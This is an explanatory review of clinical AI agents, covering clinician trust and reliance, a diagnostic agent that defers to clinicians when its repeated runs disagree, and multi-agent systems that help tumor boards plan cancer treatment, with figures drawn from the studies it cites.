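# How clinicians and AI agents make decisions together, and why clinicians distrust the agents

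## Clinical AI agents, and the difference between trust and reliance

A clinical AI agent is a computer system that carries out a medical task in several steps, choosing each step based on the result of the last. It is built around a large language model (LLM), which is trained on very large amounts of text and produces text in response to text and, in many versions, images. These agents take patient histories, propose diagnoses and draft treatment plans. In most designs, a clinician remains responsible for the result and must decide in each case whether to act on it. The clinician may accept an incorrect recommendation or reject a correct one.

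### From alerts to agents

Hospitals had software to support decisions long before LLMs. The oldest kind follows fixed rules written by experts, such as showing an alert when a laboratory value crosses a threshold. Risk scores and machine-learning models, which came later, turn a patient's data into a number, such as the chance of deterioration overnight. Dinc and Ardic (2026), in *Medical AI Agents for Clinical Decision Support*, describe these tools as reactive, meaning that they take in data and produce one output, and the staff do the rest. A plain chatbot is similar, since it answers what the user typed and then waits.

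An agent adds a loop, which Dinc and Ardic break into planning (splitting a goal into steps), action (carrying out a step, such as searching the patient's record), reflection (checking the result) and memory. To decide which studies to count, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A comprehensive survey of AI agents in healthcare*, defined an agent as any system with at least one of four features: steps whose results shape later steps, calls to outside tools or databases, memory that lasts from step to step, or several roles that divide the work. Putting a medical question to a general-purpose model did not qualify. The definition is still fairly broad, and a model with one search tool would probably meet it. Several LLM agents that have different roles, exchange messages and produce one joint answer are usually called a multi-agent system.

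In a hypothetical example of this loop, a 58-year-old man comes to an emergency department with chest pain. The agent's goal is to find out whether he has an acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart muscle. The agent asks about the pain, and the man says it is sharp and gets worse when he breathes in, which is less typical of a heart attack than dull pressure. The agent then requests an electrocardiogram and a blood test for troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases. The electrocardiogram shows a fast heartbeat and no sign of a heart attack, but the troponin is slightly high.

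A fixed rule would trigger an alert for the raised troponin and do nothing more. The agent considers the result together with the pain on breathing and revises its list of possible diagnoses, because a blood clot in the lung can also strain the heart and raise troponin. It asks the patient a new question, and he reports that his left calf has been swollen for three days. The agent then runs a standard risk score for lung clots, using the older kind of tool as one step in its process, and recommends a CT scan of the lung arteries.

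At this point a physician approves or refuses the scan. A design in which a person must review, approve or be able to override the output is called human-in-the-loop. Xu and colleagues found that the systems in their survey consistently kept human approval for high-risk or irreversible actions. To help with the review, many agents display a reasoning trace, which is a record of the steps, tool calls and sources behind an answer. Some also show how uncertain the answer is. In *Agentic AI for interdisciplinary clinical decision support in high-stakes care*, Kolbinger and Kather (2026) think that traces linked to source data and guidelines could let clinicians audit a recommendation quickly.

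The loop also allows a kind of error that does not occur with a single prediction. In *AI agents in clinical practice*, Xu, Ko and Kvedar (2026) warn that one mistake can spread through dependent steps and compound before any person intervenes. Had the agent recorded the man's calf as normal, every later step might have looked sensible but led toward the wrong conclusion, and the physician would have had to go back to the bedside to notice the mistake.

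### Assessing the patient and planning the treatment

Everything up to the scan is patient-state assessment, which means finding out what is wrong with a patient, and how serious it is, from history, examination, tests and records. Someone can usually check the answer afterwards, since the scan either shows a clot or does not. Kolbinger and Kather point out that the first generation of clinical AI mostly handled problems of this kind, such as finding cancer on a mammogram, where one prediction from one type of data leads directly to one action.

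Suppose the scan shows the clot and, by chance, a two-centimeter nodule in the upper part of one lung. *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) uses a nodule like this to explain why treatment is a different sort of problem. The right plan for the same nodule can depend on the patient. An immediate biopsy might suit someone who is unlikely to come back, and a scheduled outpatient biopsy might suit someone whose health system can arrange it reliably. A PET scan could be better for someone reluctant to have an invasive procedure, and repeated imaging for someone with a short life expectancy. The invented man also needs blood thinners for his clot, which make a biopsy riskier. Planning his care takes a lung specialist and a radiologist, and perhaps a surgeon. If the nodule turns out to be cancer, his case would typically go to a tumor board,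 a regular meeting where cancer specialists agree on a treatment plan for each patient (in Britain, a multidisciplinary team meeting, or MDT).

*Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues, 2023) explains why such plans are hard to check, as background to its test of a treatment system for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. There are more options than in diagnosis, the decisions stretch over several points in time, the evidence is often thin, and experts disagree. The model behind the system, the AI Clinician, sorts patients into 750 possible states and recommends one of 25 combinations of intravenous fluid and blood-pressure drugs for each four-hour period. Whether the patient survives depends on the whole series of choices and on much else, so nobody can confirm four hours later that a given recommendation was correct.

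Sivaraman and colleagues watched 24 intensive care clinicians use the system on real patient cases. Some ignored it and some relied on it, but others followed one part of a recommendation and rejected or delayed another, which the researchers call negotiation. So even whether a clinician followed treatment advice may not have a yes-or-no answer.

Treatment decisions are also hard to grade. Goh and colleagues convened five experts for each of their written cases and had them agree on a scoring scheme that gave points for every answer the panel found reasonable. Physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 43.0%, and physicians without it scored 35.7%. The scheme has no pass mark and doesn't deduct points for wrong answers, so neither score can be used to judge whether the care was good or bad. In 29 of the 31 studies that *Applications of large language models in tumor boards* covers, researchers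 took the shortcut of comparing the model's plan with the board's own decision, so a plan counted as "correct" if it agreed with the board.

### What a clinician believes and what a clinician does

Much of the vocabulary for the human side comes from research on autopilots and factory controls. In *Trust in automation*, Lee and See (2004) define trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is the behavior of following the agent's advice. In their account, trust guides reliance but does not fully determine it. A physician may trust an agent but have no time to open it. Another may distrust it but still follow its advice at the end of a night shift because working through the case alone would take another twenty minutes.

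Lee and See also ask whether trust matches what the machine can do, which they call calibration. Trust that exceeds the machine's capability is overtrust, and trust that falls short of it is distrust. By that standard, low trust in a bad agent is well calibrated. Calibration gets harder when one system does many things. An agent could be reliable at reading laboratory results but poor at spotting drug interactions, and a single overall impression of it would be wrong about one or the other.

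Patients need clinicians to rely on AI agents appropriately, which means following the advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Raees and Papangelis (2026) argue in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* that neither trust questionnaires nor simple rates of agreement with the agent can measure this. For example, suppose an agent gives 100 diagnostic recommendations, 80 right and 20 wrong, and two physicians each review all of them.

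| Outcome | Physician A | Physician B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct advice followed | 72 | 58 |
| Correct advice rejected | 8 | 22 |
| Wrong advice followed | 6 | 20 |
| Wrong advice rejected | 14 | 0 |

Both physicians followed the agent 78 times. A hospital that tracked only acceptance would see no difference between them, yet A responded appropriately in 86 cases and B in 58. B's review did harm, in fact: it caught none of the agent's errors and threw out 22 correct answers. (Accepting everything without a glance would have given 80 correct diagnoses, which is the figure that any human check has to beat. And rejecting wrong advice is only half the job, since the physician still has to find the right answer.)

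The failure in the third row is called automation bias, or over-reliance. It means following a machine's wrong advice despite evidence that should have prompted doubt. Lee and See give two examples from transport. The crew of an Airbus A320 left the autopilot in control while it flew the aircraft into a crash, and the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* let a faulty navigation system carry them off course for 24 hours before they ran aground. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, Sánchez (2026) describes a safer habit for physicians, who would form a hypothesis first, then treat the system's output as one more piece of evidence and look into any disagreement. He presents this as a conceptual ideal, not as a type of physician that anyone has observed.

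Under-reliance means rejecting correct advice. One cause is algorithm aversion, in which people reject a machine's correct advice because it comes from a machine. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) studied this by asking people to forecast outcomes such as how well business school applicants would later do. In the main experiment, some participants first watched a statistical model make 15 forecasts, including errors. All participants then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine a cash bonus. Those who had watched the model were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it beat the human forecaster. People lost confidence in the model faster than in a human who made the same mistake. The participants were laypeople, mostly young, and the model was a formula that could not explain or defend its forecasts, so the result may apply only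 partly to a physician using an LLM agent.

Not every rejection is aversion, of course. Physician B may have had sound reasons, on the facts available, for some of the 22.

Over-reliance and aversion can occur in the same group of clinicians. *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) reports over-reliance at 23.9% and aversion at 4.6% for a single agent. Studies disagree on how experience affects either one. *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, an experiment on ear infections with primary care physicians and medical students, found both problems greatest among the students. Its index of automation bias was 1.4 for students and 0.9 for physicians with at least 11 years of work experience, and its index of harmful aversion was 1.1 and 0.68. But in earlier experiments summarized by Sivaraman and colleagues, novices over-relied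 on bad advice, while experienced clinicians often dismissed advice regardless of its quality.

Experience with a system may not correct either error unless people learn whether its answers were right. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people discuss five reasoning questions in turn with an LLM that argued for an assigned answer. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they came to follow an always-right assistant 67% of the time and an always-wrong one 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the always-wrong assistant still persuaded them 48% of the time, against 38% for the always-right one. The questions were physics, logic and probability puzzles chosen because people find them hard, and a physician has more knowledge to set against a bad clinical argument. But treatment decisions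 tend to lack this kind of feedback, and an emergency physician may never hear what happened to the man with the nodule.

### How far the field had come by late 2026

Research on clinical agents has grown very quickly, and most of it has taken place away from patients. Of the 223 studies in the survey by Xu, Li and colleagues, 103 relied mainly on benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions with known answers. Another 38 used simulated settings and 30 used old patient records. Only 6 were pilot deployments and 6 were prospective studies, which follow a plan fixed in advance and involve real patients in live care. The survey's search closed in October 2025, so it omits the past year's work, but later reviews report much the same pattern. In November, Ardic (2026) still found relatively little prospective evaluation in routine practice.

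Reviewers disagree about whether clinical agents have had few prospective evaluations or none. Kolbinger and Kather wrote in June 2026 that these agents had not yet been evaluated prospectively, which is hard to reconcile with the six studies in the survey. Much of the disagreement is probably about definitions. Kolbinger and Kather have in mind systems that coordinate several specialist agents on decisions such as who receives a liver transplant, whereas the survey's four-feature test includes far simpler tools. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* cites an earlier review by Gorenshtein and colleagues that found 20 peer-reviewed studies of agents in clinical medicine and no prospective multicenter trials.

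The shortage matters especially for questions of trust. A benchmark run can measure how often an agent errs, but not the four outcomes in the table, because it involves no clinician who could accept a wrong answer or reject a right one. Studies that do measure those outcomes have a different limitation, since 20 of the 22 experiments Raees and Papangelis reviewed tested novices.

Companies have released clinical AI agents without waiting for better evidence. Xu, Ko and Kvedar listed 29 agents, some of them research prototypes and others products, for tasks ranging from rare-disease diagnosis to billing calls. They graded the evidence for each agent from E0 to E3. Twenty had no peer-reviewed evaluation (E0), and the other nine had early observational or simulated testing (E1). None had reached E2, which requires a prospective study of the agent's effect on clinical work.

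## A diagnostic agent that defers when its answers vary

*On-premise medical AI agents for reliable clinical decision-making* (Zhang, Wölflein and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that works through each emergency case five times and passes the case to a clinician if its five diagnoses differ too much. This is a form of selective autonomy, in which the agent handles the cases it is reliable on and leaves the rest to a clinician. It picks out some of the likely errors for physicians, who would otherwise have to review every diagnosis without knowing where to look.

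Zhang and colleagues divide trust in such an agent into two parts. Operational trust concerns control of the data and the model. A hospital wants to know that patient records stay on its own computers, that staff can audit what the agent did, and that the model will not change without notice. Decisional trust concerns whether a clinician can rely on a particular answer. A hospital can gain much of the operational trust it needs by running the agent on its own machines ("on-premise") with an open-weight model, which anyone can download and use. This does not increase decisional trust, because a local model can be as wrong as one in the cloud.

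Decisional trust in this sense describes the agent's output rather than a clinician's attitude, so it differs slightly from what Lee and See mean by trust. No clinician used the agent in the study, which tested whether its answers deserve to be relied on and whether a computer can identify in advance the ones that do.

### A simulated emergency visit

The main test used 551 emergency cases from the records of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Each patient had one of seven conditions: appendicitis, cholecystitis (an inflamed gallbladder), diverticulitis (inflamed pouches in the bowel wall), pancreatitis, pneumonia, a blood clot in the lung or a urinary tract infection. One LLM played the patient and another the physician. Zhang and colleagues adapted this setup from MIRA, an earlier agent that Ferber, Hilgers and colleagues describe in *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence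 agents* (2026).

A visit starts with the patient's main complaint, such as pain in the lower right abdomen. The simulated patient has the complaint, a summary of the medical history and, if the record contains one, a list of medications. It is instructed not to invent symptoms. The physician agent asks questions and calls tools that return findings from the real record: the physical examination, blood and urine tests, microbiology and radiology. It can also prescribe medication and order procedures. Each result is added as text to what the agent has already gathered. The visit ends when the agent submits a single diagnosis with a reasoning trace, or after ten turns. The agent reads the radiologist's report, not the scan, so a human expert has already done some of the diagnostic work.

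With Qwen-3.5, the best of four open-weight models, the agent's diagnosis matched the hospital's in 90.0% of cases. GPT-5.2, which runs on OpenAI's servers, reached 90.7% with the same tools. Keeping the data in the hospital therefore lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point, at least for these seven conditions. On a larger set of 2,400 patients with abdominal pain and one of four diagnoses, Qwen-3.5 scored 83.8%, compared with 70.5% for the previous best open-weight result. In many of its errors on both sets, the agent confused conditions that look alike, such as pancreatitis and cholecystitis.

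The researchers also tried adding a second agent, built on the medical model MedGemma, as a critic. The physician agent could show it a list of possible diagnoses before submitting, and the critic would point out weaknesses and dangerous alternatives. Accuracy was 87.1% with the critic and 88.4% without it, although pneumonia was a partial exception. This result gave no reason to complicate the design, so the researchers ran everything else with a single physician agent. However, adding one optional critic is a much weaker test than using a full panel of simulated specialists.

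### How uncertainty builds up over a visit

A hospital can infer little about an individual patient's diagnosis from an average accuracy of 90%. It needs an estimate of how uncertain each diagnosis is, which is harder to get for a visit with many steps than for a single question.

*Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) treats an agent's run as a chain in which every action leads to an observation, such as a patient's reply or a test result. The run's total uncertainty is that of the opening request plus whatever each action and observation adds, given everything before it. As a rough illustration, suppose a visit has ten steps, each step is right 98% of the time, and no later step repairs an earlier mistake. All ten steps will be right in about 82% of visits.

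Steps can also remove uncertainty. For example, a CT scan that shows a clot settles a question that ten minutes of conversation could not. Oh and colleagues point out that most existing methods track only how uncertainty builds up and leave out what the agent learns by asking.

A confidence score based only on the final diagnosis can miss an early mistake. If the agent records a swollen calf as normal, for example, the wrong diagnosis then fits everything in its notes. Repeating the whole visit gives the agent another chance to ask about the calf and reach a different diagnosis.

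### Four signals of a wrong answer

Zhang and colleagues compared four signals, none of which requires knowing the right answer. They calculated each one separately for the diagnosis and the reasoning trace. For this part of the study, they used GLM-4.5-Air, the open-weight model that had scored 88.4%, rather than the slightly more accurate Qwen-3.5.

An LLM writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The token probability score is the geometric mean of the probabilities of the tokens in the answer, which for k tokens is the k-th root of their product. Long disease names can inflate averages of this kind. *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (Ren, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a wrong diagnosis of anticholinergic toxicity, which a model wrote as five tokens. The model was very uncertain about the first token, "Ant",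 but the remaining four were nearly inevitable after it, so the average was 0.754.

The hedging score uses a list of 35 words such as "may", "possible" and "unlikely". If a text has k words and h of them are hedges, the score is 1 − h/(k + 1), so a 99-word explanation with five hedges scores 0.95. The score doesn't account for what each hedge refers to, so "Pneumonia is unlikely" lowers it even in a confident argument for appendicitis.

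A third score, the density of clinical terms, is the share of the text that names diseases, symptoms, body parts, procedures and the like. The researchers included it to test whether answers rich in medical content were also more reliable.

To measure agreement, the researchers ran each visit five times from the start. A small language model turned each diagnosis into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and they calculated how similar each pair of lists was, with 1 for identical diagnoses. The score is the average over all ten pairs. If four runs give the same diagnosis in the same words and the fifth gives one whose similarity to the others is 0.5, six pairs score 1 and four score 0.5, for an average of 0.80. One run that differs can be enough to send a case to a clinician. Differences in wording also lower the score, even if the diagnosis is the same, which may explain some of the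 unnecessary deferrals described below.

The researchers compared the signals by AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would give 0.5 and a perfect signal 1. Agreement between diagnoses reached 0.860 and token probability 0.747. Hedging worked best in the reasoning trace, at 0.792, probably because a one-line diagnosis leaves little room to express doubt. The density of clinical terms reached 0.674 for the diagnosis but only 0.426 for the trace, so a clinician who took technical language in the trace as a sign of competence would have done no better than guessing.

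Agreement was also the best diagnostic signal for the other three open-weight models. The comparison left out an obvious alternative, asking the model to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. Ren and colleagues compared 27 methods on medical consultations, and on two of their three data sets these ratings separated right from wrong diagnoses better than either probability or agreement. On the third, agreement did best. Oh and colleagues tested stated confidence and token probability on long customer-service tasks and got AUCs between 0.47 and 0.69. They think repeated runs require too much computation for long tasks. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, five runs used about five times as much computation as one. A hospital might accept that for a ten-turn visit but not for a task with hundreds of steps.

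### The rule at a threshold of 0.90

The deferral rule keeps a case if its agreement score is at least 0.90 and otherwise sends it to a clinician. Applied to the 551 cases, it gives this result:

| | Agent right | Agent wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept by the agent | 269 | 3 | 272 |
| Deferred to a clinician | 230 | 49 | 279 |

The agent keeps 49.4% of cases and is right in 98.9% of them. Of its 52 errors, 49 end up in the deferred group. (The table implies an overall accuracy of 90.6%, slightly above the model's 88.4%, because it gives each case one verdict across its five runs, whereas 88.4% is the average for single runs.)

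However, many of the deferrals are unnecessary. Of every 100 cases that reach the clinician, about 82 already have a correct diagnosis. This is still a much better tradeoff than deferring based on token probability. At the strictest probability threshold that Zhang and colleagues report, 0.98, the agent keeps only 22.5% of cases and is right in 97.6% of them, or about three errors in 124 patients.

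Three errors in 272 cases are too few to estimate the error rate precisely. The data are compatible with a rate from about 0.4% to about 3%. At the same threshold, increasing the number of runs from three to ten reduced the errors among kept cases from seven to one, but also reduced the share of cases kept from 51.7% to 46.3%.

The researchers conclude that each installation needs its own calibrated threshold. When they replaced the small model that compares diagnoses, the share of cases kept at a threshold of 0.85 rose from 62.6% to 73.9%, with no gain in accuracy. A single threshold might also protect older patients less well, since the agent was less accurate for them on both Boston data sets.

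The rule performed considerably worse on harder cases. VivaBench is a set of 990 cases from published case reports, which tend to describe unusual patients. Qwen-3.5 was right in 72.2% of them, and the AUC for agreement fell to 0.719. The rule's best accuracy on the cases it kept was 89.9%, with 32.0% of cases kept. At that accuracy, about 32 of 317 patients would be misdiagnosed without a clinician reviewing their cases. The 98.9% figure therefore applies to seven common conditions at one hospital.

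### Errors that every run repeats

Comparing runs can reveal an error only if at least one run avoids it, and some of the VivaBench errors recurred across runs. In one case with high blood calcium, the agent settled on multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, when the patient had an overactive parathyroid gland. Physicians who reviewed such cases found that the agent had fixed on a familiar explanation and given too little weight to the finding that ruled it out. Ren and colleagues give a simpler example in which a patient reports only a fever. Flu, a cold and pneumonia are all plausible, but a model that has learned to favor common diseases may answer "flu" every time.

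Such errors were common in one test of a small model. *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency of Small Open-Source Language Models* (2026) reports that Gemma 2 chose the same wrong option under five different prompt styles on 77 of 200 medical exam questions. The rate may differ for Zhang and colleagues' agent, because they used much stronger models and because rewording a question is not the same as repeating a visit.

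More capable models may not solve the problem. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, asked models trivia and science questions and picked out the errors that appeared in the original answer and in all 15 repeats. Larger models made fewer errors that varied, but about as many that repeated. A detector based on agreement between answers had AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92 on varying errors and 0.36 to 0.54 on repeated ones, which is no better than chance. If the same holds for clinical agents, this rule will miss a growing share of the remaining errors as models improve.

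Tan and colleagues also found that different models rarely repeat the same mistake. A larger Llama model consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where one Qwen model repeated an error. Five runs spread over several models might therefore catch more errors than five runs of one model, but the rule would then defer a case whenever a weaker model got it wrong.

### Labels, patients and missing evidence

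Some of the agent's correct answers were scored as errors. In one case, the agent diagnosed epiploic appendagitis (inflammation of a small fatty tag on the bowel) in all its runs, as the radiologist had. The record listed diverticulitis as a substitute because the hospital's coding system had no code for epiploic appendagitis. In another case, the agent answered pancreatitis and was marked wrong because the record listed cholecystitis first and pancreatitis second.

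To see how much this affected the results, physicians reviewed 181 of the cases without knowing which diagnosis came from the agent. They accepted both the agent's diagnosis and the recorded one in 81.8% of cases, and only the agent's in 4.4%. They rejected the agent's diagnosis in the other 13.8%. Errors in the recorded diagnoses therefore explain some of the agent's apparent errors, but not most.

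The simulated patients are a bigger departure from practice. Ferber and colleagues found that the simulated patient in MIRA gave answers that matched the documented history 99.3% of the time and never revealed the diagnosis too early in 933 conversations. But the documented history is a clinician's orderly summary, and a frightened person in an emergency department may leave out much of it. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* describes an experiment that compared simulated users with real people. People consulted an LLM about a medical scenario, and the researchers then repeated the experiment with LLMs in the people's place. The simulated users did better on average and varied less. In 26 of 30 scenarios, they chose the right level of care in either all ten trials or none. Their scores only weakly predicted those of real people.

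The simulated patient sits through five complete interviews, which a real patient will not do. A hospital would have to hold one interview, then either give the other runs the transcript or build a simulated patient from the notes. Either way, every run would lack whatever that interview missed, and the runs would probably agree more often than if each had held an independent interview.

Zhang and colleagues also tested the agent with an unreliable patient. They removed the complaint and the history from the simulated patient's instructions, so it had to make up a story. Accuracy fell from 90.6% to 70.2%. Agreement also fell sharply, but it still separated right from wrong diagnoses, with an AUC of 0.875. The confidence scores based on token probability and hedging barely changed overall, and for pneumonia both rose while accuracy dropped.

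This is good evidence that agreement responds to missing information, but weaker evidence that it responds to misleading information. A patient who invents a new story in each run will almost inevitably get different diagnoses. A patient who tells the same false story every time is harder to detect. One VivaBench patient had secretly taken a drug that caused the symptoms, and the agent consistently diagnosed a thyroid disorder.

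### What happens to the deferred cases

Some deferred cases need another test more than they need a clinician. In one of the Boston cases, the patient had a urinary tract infection but the record contained no urine test, and the agent's diagnosis changed from run to run. The obvious next step was to test the urine. Yang and Wu (2026), in *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, argue that letting an agent only answer or abstain hides the difference between cases that need more evidence and cases that need a clinician. They tested three recent models on 50 synthetic cases, showing each case with a quarter, half, three-quarters and all of its evidence. The models could give a diagnosis, ask for one more piece of evidence or defer to a clinician. In 137 of the 200 situations, at least two models chose different actions. One, a Qwen model, asked for more evidence in half of the cases where it already had all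 of it. The amount of work reaching clinicians would thus depend a great deal on which model a hospital installed.

The benefit of deferring cases to clinicians depends on how well they review them. If clinicians got all 279 deferred cases right, 548 of the 551 patients would end up with the correct diagnosis. If they just approved the agent's answers, the total would be 499, the same as with no review. To beat that, they would have to be right in more than 230 of the 279 cases, or 82%.

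That is a demanding standard. Ferber and colleagues had four board-certified physicians diagnose 311 cases from the same hospital database under the same conditions as MIRA. The physicians were right in 78.1% of them, compared with 87.8% for MIRA. If reviewers were right as often as those physicians, the combined accuracy of agent and reviewers would be about 88%, slightly worse than if the agent had decided every case. The deferred cases are probably also harder than average. But real reviewers would examine the patient and might see the agent's competing diagnoses, which could help them a great deal. Zhang and colleagues simulated which cases the agent would defer but not how physicians would review them, so their study can't show whether deferring would improve overall accuracy.

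Simulations of deferral usually assume that clinicians handle a deferred case as they would if there were no AI. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested that assumption with 259 clinicians in nine US states. The clinicians read written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure and decided whether to treat each patient for pneumonia, for heart failure and for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a long-term lung disease. They did three cases alone and then six with a model that estimated how likely each condition was. One group saw all the estimates. For the other group, the system hid the wrong estimates and a few correct ones, and displayed the message "the model defers to you".

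On the decisions where the model was wrong or deferred, clinicians who saw its wrong estimates were right 50% of the time, compared with 62% for clinicians working alone. Clinicians who saw deferrals instead were right 55% of the time, which was not statistically significantly different from working alone. But they failed to give a needed treatment in 42% of cases after a deferral, compared with 31% when clinicians worked alone, while unnecessary treatment stayed about the same. Before the first case with the model, everyone in the deferral group had confirmed that a deferral did not mean the condition was absent. Jabbour and colleagues suspect that some clinicians still interpreted it that way, or that the conditions still on the screen came to mind more easily.

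The model in the experiment deferred on single conditions and still showed estimates for the others. In the Boston simulation, the agent of Zhang and colleagues hands over the whole patient, which leaves the clinician no partial answer to anchor on. Familiarity with decision-support tools may also matter. Among the 78 participants who had used them in their clinical work, missed treatments rose by only 2 percentage points after a deferral, compared with 13 points among the rest. But those 78 were also older and more likely to be physicians rather than nurse practitioners or physician assistants, so their experience with the tools may not be the reason.

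## Agents that help tumor boards plan cancer treatment

Researchers have built agents to summarize a patient's history before a tumor board meets and to recommend a treatment. Clinicians rate the summaries more highly than the recommendations, but the summaries also contain serious errors, and clinicians may be less prepared to look for them.

### How a case reaches the board

Before the meeting, the treating physician goes through the patient's record and prepares a summary of the type and stage of the cancer, past treatments and their results, recent scans and laboratory tests, and other illnesses. The physician may add a question for the board or a short list of options. At the meeting, the specialists review the scans and pathology results, discuss the case and agree on a recommendation, which the physician takes back to the patient.

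Preparing one case takes from five minutes to an hour or more, according to Yim, Damm and colleagues (2026) in *Challenges in AI Based Tumor Board Case Summarization and Recommendations*. Nine of the 15 doctors they surveyed in the United States and Britain reported 10 to 20 minutes of discussion per case. But a review by the charity Cancer Research UK, cited in the University of Oxford's *Oxford-built multi-agent assistant for cancer care to be piloted* (2025), found that teams often have less than two minutes per patient and that missing information postpones 7% of cases. A board can't reread a long record in two minutes, so it has to take the summary largely on trust.

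### TrustedMDT

The Oxford announcement introduced TrustedMDT, a multi-agent system that the oncologist Andrew Soltan and his colleagues designed for tumor boards. It has three main agents, each of which directs its own sub-agents. One reads the health record and writes a summary suited to the type of tumor. Another uses international standards to work out the cancer's stage from the tumor's size and how far it has spread. The third drafts a treatment plan based on guidelines from the American NCCN and the European ESMO, according to the University of Oxford's *An AI Copilot for Cancer Care, from Oxford University*. Soltan expects this structure to reduce guessing, because the system has to work through the guidelines and check its work against the patient's history.

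Suppose the 58-year-old man's lung nodule turns out to be cancer. The first agent should report the biopsy result and the recent blood clot. The second might conclude that the tumor is small and has not spread, and the third would then probably propose surgery, a standard treatment at that stage. If the summary left out the clot and the blood thinners, the stage would still be right and the plan would still follow the guideline, but the surgeon would not know about the bleeding risk. A board that read only the final plan would be unlikely to notice the omission.

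TrustedMDT works inside Microsoft Teams, which Oxford's boards already use for their meetings. Clinicians can give the agents new information during the discussion and ask for the reasons behind a recommendation. The clinicians make the final decision.

In the first of the evaluation's two phases, the researchers run the system on anonymous cancer cases and compare its output with expert decisions and physicians' preferences. In the second, clinicians from Oxford University Hospitals use it in simulated meetings, and the researchers study how well it summarizes information, supports discussion and drafts plans. The hospital's listing, *Evaluation and simulated pilot deployment of "TrustedMDT-Copilot"*, also describes the pilot as simulated, so the system would not guide the care of real patients.

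*The TrustedMDT multi-agent ai copilot for tumour boards* (Soltan, Patel and Sharma, 2025) set out the protocol in November 2025. The team does not appear to have published any results in the year since. The university said at the outset that the tool would need further studies before it could be considered safe for clinical use, and those studies are still needed.

### The software underneath, and a way to grade summaries

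TrustedMDT runs on Microsoft's Healthcare Agent Orchestrator, whose evaluations are the closest available evidence on how such a system performs. Blondeel, Preston and colleagues (2025), in *Demo*, describe it as a kind of group chat between clinicians and specialized agents for patient history, radiology, pathology, staging, guidelines and clinical trials. A coordinating agent, the orchestrator, decides which agents a case needs, controls whose turn it is and records intermediate results. A clinician can also address one agent directly, for example to get a timeline of past treatments with a citation for each entry.

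Blondeel and colleagues built a measure called TBFact to grade the summaries. It compares two summaries fact by fact, because they can share most of their words and still differ on a crucial test result. An LLM splits the agent's summary and a reference summary based on the clinicians' own into short factual claims and rates the importance of each claim as high, medium or low. It then checks whether the other summary supports each claim fully, partly or not at all. TBFact counts mismatches as either omissions or unsupported additions.

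The main score is recall, the share of the reference facts that the agent's summary contains, with half credit for partial matches. For example, if the reference summary has 20 facts and the agent reports 15 correctly, gives three with the wrong date and leaves out two, its recall is (15 + 3 × 0.5) / 20, or 0.825. Precision is the share of the agent's facts that the reference supports.

Blondeel and colleagues tested the patient history agent on the records of 71 cancer patients. It captured 94% of the high-importance information counting partial matches, and its recall was 0.84 under the stricter standard. Recall was 0.66 with a generic prompt, so much of the agent's performance came from instructions about what boards look for.

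The reference summaries were short and uneven, so an agent could capture nearly everything in them and still omit something important. Human reviewers agreed with the LLM 88% of the time on whether a fact had support, but only 60% of the time on how important it was. Two human reviewers agreed with each other on importance 66% of the time, so the task is hard for people too. The test also covered only one agent working alone, not staging, treatment planning or the coordination of several agents, which are most of what TrustedMDT adds. The review *Agentic systems in computational pathology* (2026) classes the orchestrator as an integration prototype that still lacks clinical validation.

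Physicians at the Mayo Clinic have since tried the summaries. *A Retrospective Evaluation of the Microsoft Healthcare Agent Orchestrator* (2026) reports that oncology fellows needed about 14 minutes less per patient to review one of the system's summaries than to write their own. Some of that saving may have come from the fellows already knowing the cases, and only five physicians completed the 57 surveys. At Stanford, AI-generated summaries have been used in live meetings. Ellis-Caleo, Keyes and colleagues first set up a workflow that needed a lot of manual work, then developed automated versions to replace it (*Development, Evaluation, and Deployment of a Multi-Agent System for Thoracic Tumor Board*).

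### An agent that gathers its own evidence

In *Development and validation of an autonomous artificial intelligence agent for clinical decision-making*, Ferber, El Nahhas and colleagues (2025) tested whether an agent could go beyond summarizing and produce a treatment plan. They gave GPT-4 tools for finding information missing from the written case. In one simulated case, the agent used the program MedSAM to outline a tumor on scans from different dates, then calculated that the tumor's area had grown by a factor of 3.89. It also looked up the patient's mutations in OncoKB, a precision oncology database, and searched PubMed and Google. Other tools could write reports on CT and MRI images or predict certain genetic changes from microscope slides. After using the tools, the agent retrieved relevant passages from a collection of about 6,800 medical documents and wrote an answer with citations.

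The researchers wrote 20 cases, mainly about digestive cancers, and listed 109 statements that good answers should contain. GPT-4 alone included 30.3% of these statements, and the agent included 87.2%. The agent also made 56 of the 64 required tool calls.

Much of this gain probably came from access to information. GPT-4 alone could not measure the tumors, so it often gave generic or hypothetical advice where the agent could report that the disease had progressed. The comparison shows that an agent needs such tools, but it doesn't show that the agent reasons better than the model inside it. GPT-4 is also an old model now. The cases were easier than real records in some ways, since each fit on about a page and a radiologist had chosen the single image slices the agent analyzed.

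Four experts divided the agent's answers into 245 parts and judged 223 correct, 16 wrong but not harmful and 6 potentially harmful. Its citations were less reliable than its statements. Of 257 citations, 59 were irrelevant to the claim and 4 contradicted it. A physician who assumed that each citation supported its claim would have been wrong about a quarter of the time.

### Summaries score higher than recommendations

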